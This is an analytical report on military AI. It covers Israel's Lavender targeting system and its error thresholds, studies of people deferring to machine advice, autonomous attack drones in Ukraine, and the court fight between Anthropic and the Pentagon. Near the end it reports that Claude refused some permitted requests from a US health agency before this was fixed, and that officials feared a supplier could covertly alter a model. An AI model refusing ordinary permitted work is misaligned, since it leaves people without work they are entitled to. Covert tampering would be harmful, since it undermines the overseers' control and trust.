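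Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five for a time and then rose again. The army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. Another program estimated how many people were in a house by reducing its prewar number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A third, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man came home. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside.

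The accounts are not entirely consistent. One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. Different officers may have seen different parts of the operation.

The Gospel, another AI system, was publicly known before Lavender. In December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets and that, according to the military, AI had selected many of them. The military claimed that the Gospel helped it find combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

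### The Israeli military's denial, and what outsiders have found

In its response, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm.

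Part of this could be true even if the officers' accounts are accurate, since an army may have directives that its staff do not follow. But the denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist directly contradicts those accounts. It is also hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of an army AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and he emphasised that humans made the final decisions.

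Outsiders have settled only part of this. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* report and conclude that the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

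The military itself says that software helps its analysts find targets. The figures of 37,000 people, a 10 per cent error rate and 20 seconds per name still rest on unnamed officers' accounts, and the 20 seconds is the most disputed. But if Kahn and colleagues are right about the commanders, the level of confidence those commanders accepted would matter a great deal even if officers had spent an hour on every name.

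### Moving the threshold

Suppose that a program scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Lowest score marked | Fighters marked | Other people marked | Share wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 80 | 23,000 | 7,000 | 23% |
| 70 | 26,000 | 24,000 | 48% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 10,000 people, half of whom are not fighters. Lowering it to 70 adds another 20,000, of whom 17,000 are not fighters. The software stays the same, and if the army had tested it at a threshold of 90, officers might still believe it was 90 per cent accurate.

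B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that when it defined Hamas operatives more broadly, the program began marking police and civil defence workers. Abraham does not report the threshold at which staff took their sample. An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. But B. called 37,000 the peak, so the army may have reached it at a looser threshold than the one it tested, and the number wrongly marked could be higher. This figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not necessarily bomb everyone Lavender marked.

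The threshold also affects proportionality. Suppose commanders accept 15 civilian deaths per junior militant and every strike reaches this limit. If every target were a fighter, 100 strikes would kill 100 fighters and 1,500 civilians. But 100 strikes on people whom the software marked only because the threshold had dropped from 90 to 80 would kill 50 fighters, 50 people marked by mistake and 1,500 civilians around them, or 31 civilians for each fighter. A commander who thought killing a junior militant could justify at most 15 civilian deaths would have accepted about twice that, possibly without knowing it.

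Someone also has to decide what the program should detect. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they trained it partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Civilians whose phone use resembled that of these employees would then have received higher scores. The sample check might not have revealed this, because staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing.

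The officer who approves targets in such a system has little power. He can remove a name from the list, but whoever sets the threshold can add 10,000 names without reading one, and whoever labels the training data influences every score. Both have the power Lukes described, to set other people's options. Commanders shared this power with engineers because they could change the threshold, and some of it reached fairly junior staff. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

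B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. Arkin makes a similar argument, that machines need not feel anger. But another officer thought the policy on civilian deaths had "an element of revenge". If so, using software that felt no anger did not help the families in the houses, because angry people had set the limits on civilian deaths.

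### Three experiments on following a machine's advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to choose targets in a simulated drone war, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to identify it as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it was fallible, but they did not know that its advice was random.

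In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed their answer in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. People still reversed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box.

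These declines apply only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Averaged over all rounds, accuracy in the first experiment fell to roughly 63 per cent. Deferring to the robot was not necessarily foolish, since the participants who changed their minds had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, and the machine was supposed to be good at processing images. But nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not learn that its advice was worthless. The officers Abraham interviewed described a similar lack of feedback, because the army had stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants.

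In the second study, people could check the advice for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background in AI and dropped to 16 per cent among those with the most. People also switched more often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Some of the advice was correct, so these rates show how often people deferred to AI, not how often it misled them.

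In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants, who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

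Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that the cadets' training had not made them more willing to accept good advice. This finding looks less secure. The researchers counted 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if they had included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet's first answer was already right. Some of the apparent rejections may therefore come from people who agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

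People may defer less to machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But they were describing their own reasoning, which is weaker evidence than their behavior. Someone who distrusts a computer's ethics might still trust it to identify a member of Hamas.

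### From cadets to targeting officers

None of these studies observed officers choosing real targets. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble actual military procedures, and recommend repeating the work with soldiers. The cadets are closer to real officers, but they answered a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues also compared cadets surveyed in 2025 with members of the public surveyed in 2022. They argue that the three-year gap makes little difference, but people became much more familiar with AI in that time.

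Trained officers could do better than any of these groups, because they know their work and may have to answer for mistakes. But B. said he approved dozens of targets a day, and a long run of correct recommendations may make people less careful, so officers could also do worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the same is true of officers, improving the software would reduce its errors but could make officers more likely to miss those that remained.

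The experiments also measured what people do when they are free to judge for themselves, but the officers Abraham interviewed said the army had asked them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from procedures that direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and attribute the latter to the organisation. A cadet who had learned to question AI could do little if his orders were to check only that the target was a man.

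### Time, independent evidence and freedom to refuse

The voice check that B. described would have caught some mistakes. If 3 in every 10 people wrongly marked were women, it would have reduced the errors from 10 in 100 to 7 in 97 by removing them. But he said that most mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The check would have missed all of these, because it relied on the same phone that had caused the software's error.

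To check a target, an analyst needs evidence that the software did not use, such as a witness report. Suppose that, for every 100 people marked, an analyst with such evidence rejected 8 of the 10 wrongly marked and 9 of the 90 real fighters. That would leave 83 targets, 2 of them wrong, so the error rate would fall from 10 to 2.4 per cent. Commanders would have to accept the loss of nine real targets. Independent evidence may become harder to find if language-model agents combine all the available intelligence before an analyst sees any of it.

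This kind of review takes time. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 in about 206 hours, while 100 analysts spending an hour on each would need a little over nine 40-hour weeks. An officer who defended the use of Lavender told Abraham that nobody wants to put that effort into a junior militant during a war. If the militant is about to attack, people could die because of the delay. But the need for speed is a weaker argument for bombing a low-importance target while he is asleep at home, especially given the legal duty to verify targets where feasible. Earlier reviews were slower. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, officers told the Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off.

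Other armies face the same pressure to save staff time. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, needed 20 people to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Much of the old effort presumably went into gathering and passing on information, which software can do without reducing human judgment. An army would have to make sure that it did not also cut the time people spent deciding whether to attack.

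Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But an analyst working from a list like Lavender's knows the recommendation as soon as a file arrives, because the software has already marked everyone on the list. An army could solve this by mixing in files on people it knows are civilians. This would also show how often analysts catch a mistake, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

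An analyst who spots the mistake must also be able to reject the target. B. said his superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. If an officer has to justify every refusal but no approvals, approving will usually be easier, regardless of the evidence. An army could instead require a written reason for each approval and keep a record of refusals. If 10 per cent of the names are wrong, an officer who approves 1,000 in a row has probably approved about 100 wrong ones.

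Without these safeguards, human approval may do more to reassure the public than to protect the people on the list. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, in which support for military AI fell as automation increased and was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force. People who are more comfortable when a human approves the target probably assume that the human does more than check that the target's voice is male.

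## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without their pilot

With Lavender, software proposed the target and an officer approved it. In Ukraine, a pilot usually chooses the target, and software then steers the drone into it even if the pilot has lost contact. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person chooses what they hit. By late 2026, both armies reportedly also had drones that could find targets on their own, and the two kinds can look the same.

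### Why jamming led to target lock

A small attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. If the enemy jams these signals with radio noise, the pilot can no longer see or steer, often just before impact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes another cause of lost connections in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The mid-range Hornet drone connects to its operator through a Starlink terminal, whose antenna can lose the satellites in a steep dive.

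One solution is to connect the drone to its pilot with an optical fibre, which radio noise cannot jam. But Bondar (2026) notes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that a long cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives. The other solution is target lock, in which the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and a small computer on the drone follows it from one camera image to the next, correcting the drone's course even if the link fails. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the TFL-1, a module that takes over for the last 500 metres, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. Trench Art dates the wide use of such guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for mid-range ones.

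A drone with target lock can follow an object without recognising what it is. The basic version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam and plywood aircraft, follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. A drone that searches for its own target does need a target profile, and counts as an autonomous weapon.

Some software falls in between. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says in Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’* that his guidance system has been trained on cars and motorcycles and adjusts to the car when he sets an aim point during the approach. He normally wants this, but if a military lorry were parked beside a civilian van, the software might determine which of them the drone hit.

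### Where the known drones fall

| Drone | What its software reportedly does | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 module (Ukraine) | Holds a target the pilot marked | Its manufacturer and a Ukrainian analyst |
| Basic Molniya (Russia) | Holds a target the operator marked | Russian specialist media |
| Lancet (Russia) | Refines the final approach | An operator and the manufacturer; Ukrainian specialists doubt one claimed case |
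| Hornet (Ukraine) | Holds a marked target, or finds one in a given area | Analysts, who differ |
| V2U (Russia) | Searches for and selects targets | Ukrainian examiners of captured drones |
| Some Molniyas and Gerans (Russia) | Search for and select targets | Ukrainian investigators and officials |

The V2U is the best documented of the drones said to choose their own targets. Those that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had a powerful Nvidia computer but no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have steered them after launch. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The evidence for how V2Us select targets is less direct. Bondar cites a report that in May 2025 seven of them left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had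 modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

A Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators say it had no radio antenna and chose its final target itself, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. The missing antenna alone would not prove this, since someone could have programmed the drone to hit that petrol station. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, says in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* that Ukraine detects dozens of Molniyas with autonomous functions near Zaporizhzhia every day. In December he said that some drones sent against Kyiv search for a target until they run out of fuel, according to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*. All these accounts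 come from Ukraine, which is a party to the war but also has the wreckage.

It is similarly unclear whether a person selects the Hornet's targets. Zhluktenko says that a person does. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones toward a rough area and have AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Both could be right if the drone has more than one mode. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* reports a claim by a Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, that drones chose and attacked targets on their own in earlier tests near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, but nobody seems to have verified it.

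This problem arose earlier in Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the country's government had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with drones that included the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel said the Kargu-2 could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had killed anyone in that mode. The drone's manufacturer said that an operator must choose the target.

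### What the hit rates count

The best-known figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which CSIS, a Washington research institute, published in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It reports that drones succeed in about 10 to 20 per cent of attacks without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it, counting a success as landing within a "reasonable radius" rather than hitting a precise point. At those rates, an army would need five to ten drones per success without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it. The figures are rough, since CSIS also describes the improvement as "three to four times" while its percentages imply 3.5 to 8 times. Some of the people interviewed also sell the technology.

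Ukraine's defence ministry has since tested drones from seven companies under the same conditions. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Six companies' drones passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. A drone that hit only half the time would have an even chance of passing, so the result suggests that most of the drones are more accurate than that, but it doesn't show by how much. The ministry also says that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold this year, but it doesn't give a starting figure.

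These numbers measure whether a drone reaches its target, not whether the target was the right one, which matters more for drones that search. Rob Lee, an American military analyst quoted in OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*, says that automatic recognition on Russian drones often produces false positives and that nobody should use it without human involvement. The numbers also don't come close to supporting the claim, made to NPR by the founder of The Fourth Law, that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective".

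### Who decides what a drone attacks

With simple target lock, the pilot still makes the most important choice, which is what to attack. The software makes that choice easier to carry out, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. This helps an army short of trained pilots, but half an hour leaves little time to learn how the recognition software fails.

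The unit commander decides where and when to send the drones. If the drones search for targets, this may be the last human decision before the strike. The ministry influences that decision through a points system that rewards units for recorded strikes. Army Technology reports that Russian personnel were the most frequent targets among 820,000 recorded engagements, with 240,000 killed or wounded. It quotes Andriy Dovbenko, a Ukrainian defence expert, who observes that units get no points for lives saved. A commander can still send drones on other missions, but the unit may earn fewer points.

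The firm that trains the recognition model decides which things the drone can tell apart. ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, recognises categories including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries and tanks. Recognising a civilian car could help a drone either avoid it or attack it, depending on which categories somebody has marked as permitted targets.

The ministry has power over the firms because it has the footage they need. The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that the ministry opened its combat data to allies and companies in March 2026. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data*, the collection includes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Firms train their models on a ministry platform without direct access to the sensitive databases.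 The ministry can therefore favour some projects over others, and it runs the tests that lead to procurement.

UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes videos of attacks on soldiers and vehicles, including a soldier who jumps and a driver who swerves to avoid a drone. Footage from attack flights will mostly show people whom a pilot had already decided to attack. Unless the ministry adds enough examples of civilians, the wounded and people surrendering, a model trained on it could learn to recognise targets well but protected people badly. Models that foreign companies train on the same footage could have the same weakness when used in other wars.

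### How an update can change the target

Ukrainian firms build small models that they can retrain quickly. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Russian troops have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse recognition software. A model that nobody updated would soon start missing real targets. The Russian drone manufacturer Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that automates retraining with a user's own footage, in a version for units in the field.

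But an update can also change what a drone is allowed to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander orders attacks on military lorries along a road and a unit sends 100 drones with target lock. Sixty hit the lorries their pilots marked, 20 miss, and 20 lose sight of their lorry behind trees and crash. Engineers then install an update that makes a drone look for another matching vehicle if it loses the first. The next day the commander gives the same order and the pilots mark lorries as before. Again 20 drones lose their targets, but this time they hit 14 other military vehicles and 6 civilian ones.

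If the unit counts every vehicle hit, its success rate has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. But in those 20 attacks the drones acted as autonomous weapons. Neither the commander nor the pilots chose this, and the engineers may have thought they were just reducing waste. If jamming had cut the video, the unit might not have learned about the six civilian vehicles. An engineer who acted in good faith would probably not be criminally liable, but the change should have required somebody's approval.

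The Ukrainian company DevDroid faces a similar choice about the remotely controlled machine guns it sells, which detect and follow people but do not fire automatically. "We can enable it," its representative Vadym said of automatic fire, adding that the company first needs more experience and feedback from ground troops, according to Digi24's *Dronele care vânează soldați*. The company's caution is reassuring, but it would be safer if the decision did not depend on it.

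An army cannot hold a full legal review every time the enemy repaints its lorries. It could quickly approve updates that only help a drone recognise the same military objects, and require a full review and a commander's explicit consent for updates that add a category of target or let the drone choose a replacement target. Even the quick updates would need testing on civilian vehicles, because a model retrained to classify striped lorries as military might do the same with a delivery van that has a striped logo.

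### What self-defence can justify

Ukraine is defending itself against a larger army, and CSIS describes replacing soldiers with unmanned systems as "an existential necessity" for its forces. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that the country has less than two years to master AI-powered drone warfare before autonomous weapons make the battlefield "totally ruthless" (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*). On this view, it would be wrong to ask Ukrainians to accept more deaths, or defeat, to keep a pilot in control until impact.

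The argument is convincing for target lock. Necessity usually requires that no less harmful method would achieve the same result, and the alternatives here are to send several more drones, send soldiers, or let an armed drone crash wherever it loses its signal. The argument is even stronger when nobody is aboard the target. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes an interceptor that automated 95 per cent of an attack on a Russian Shahed drone, where the main danger to people on the ground would be falling debris.

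The same justification is harder to apply to drones that search for targets. If a Hornet's Starlink connection usually works until the final dive, an operator could approve the target before the dive begins. Ukraine would need to show that jamming prevents this on a particular route, or that it lacks the people to watch so many drones. A shortage of people is a serious problem for a country under invasion, but some of the extra risk would fall on civilians driving in occupied territory, many of them Ukrainians whom the army is fighting to free.

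A just cause also does not relax the laws of war, which bind both sides equally. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer allowed an exception for a "supreme emergency", in which a community faces imminent catastrophe and cannot otherwise survive. Using target lock does not require this exception. To excuse indiscriminate searching drones on this ground, Ukraine would have to show that its survival depended on them, not just that they were useful.

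The argument from necessity also tends to spread from one army to the other. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, describes a spiral in which attrition and jamming drive both armies to develop new drones. Russia cannot claim self-defence for its invasion, but its pilots face the same jamming, and it can copy whatever works. Ukraine may then lose much of its advantage while both armies keep the less supervised weapons. Ukraine therefore has a reason to want limits on both sides, but not to give up target lock unilaterally.

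### Surrender, civilians and other armed groups

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour reaches its target in 18 seconds if it locks on from 500 metres away, and in 36 seconds from a kilometre. A soldier might drop his rifle and raise his hands in that time, but if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the drone off. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, but a soldier who sees no enemy troops may have nothing to surrender to except a drone's camera, so it matters whether anyone is watching. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS said that he saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered.

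Drones that search for people would have to recognise surrender and injury themselves. Vadym doubts that they can even tell the two armies apart reliably, because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may wear the same uniform. Yuriy Myronenko, then a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, said that a human should make the final decision in such cases, according to Digi24. A sensible minimum would be to keep people out of the target profiles of searching drones, as the ICRC proposes, and to let pilots lock onto soldiers only while they can still break off the attack. The second rule would make the lock much less useful, because its purpose is to let drones finish an attack when jamming cuts the pilot's connection.

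The danger to civilians increases with the distance a drone flies alone. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to civilians or its own side. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target's area before the drones start searching. This would limit where mistakes happen, but it would not protect civilians who live in that area or drive through it.

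Other armed groups could obtain much of this technology. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian guidance systems run on widely available parts, such as a Raspberry Pi hobby computer or a Chinese equivalent costing about $100. Bondar found that more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones came from companies based in the United States, despite sanctions. Such controls may also fail to stop a militia, which would need far fewer parts. Good combat footage is harder to get, and Ukrainian firms encrypt their software, but ZIR's developers trained their model on public data. A group willing to kill civilians would also have little reason to wait until its software made fewer mistakes.

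### Ukraine's policy on human approval

Ukraine's stated policy is that a human decides on every strike. The defence ministry repeated this in August 2026 when it announced that it wants AI guidance and related technologies in all unmanned systems at the front (LB.ua, 2026). It said that drones strike detected targets on an operator's command. In November, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a new international protocol on autonomous weapons.

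Some units appear to follow the policy closely. benborges.xyz (2025), reposting an account of a report by the German newspaper *Bild*, describes a screen where software draws boxes around possible targets and turns one red after the operator approves the attack. But the ministry's June 2026 description of its mid-range drones is harder to reconcile with the policy. An operator flies the drone to a designated grid, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. If the target is an air-defence position, the AI finds the launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target", according to the ministry, as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026).

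An operator might still approve that target before the drone dives, or the ministry might count sending the drone to the grid as the human decision. In March 2025, CSIS found that neither Ukrainian law nor policy defined an autonomous weapon in a way that would settle the question. If launching a drone counts as the human decision, the policy excludes almost nothing, because a soldier also launches every V2U.

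## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether a supplier may limit the use of its model

DevDroid can leave automatic fire switched off in its Ukrainian machine guns because it writes their software. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model has less control, since its customers decide what to connect the model to. The American company Anthropic tried to keep some control by contract, forbidding the US military to use its language model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions. When Anthropic refused, the government blacklisted the company.

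### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of them. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always contained the two restrictions.

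That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract.

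Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called his concerns "understandable", and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

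Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

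### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged one designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the other before Lin in San Francisco. The law behind the first designation lets an excluded company take its challenge straight to that appeals court (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

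| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the risk have to involve hostility or malice? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit |
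| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Congress had aimed § 3252 at covert acts such as hacking, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures and that the wrong official had written the risk assessment. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that ban. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

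In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic had argued that § 4713 requires malice, but the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory alter it through updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not such a risk under the law (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

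The different wording explains only part of the disagreement. Anthropic argued in both courts that the government had punished it for criticising official policy, which the First Amendment forbids. Lin agreed, noting that Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the designation, but the D.C. Circuit's majority did not. Hegseth made both designations at the same time and in the same dispute, so it is hard to see how one could be retaliation and the other not. However, Lin was also ruling on the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, which look most like punishment.

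The courts also differed in how willing they were to question a military judgment. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison is a reasonable basis for leaving the designation in place for a few months, but a weaker one for accepting it permanently, since the government can nearly always claim that its military needs outweigh one company's losses.

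On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

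### Was sabotage a realistic fear?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what the military asks Claude. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government offered no evidence against this and stopped relying on Michael's claim.

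It argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version in ways testers would miss. The D.C. Circuit's majority found this fear reasonable, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining operations, as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

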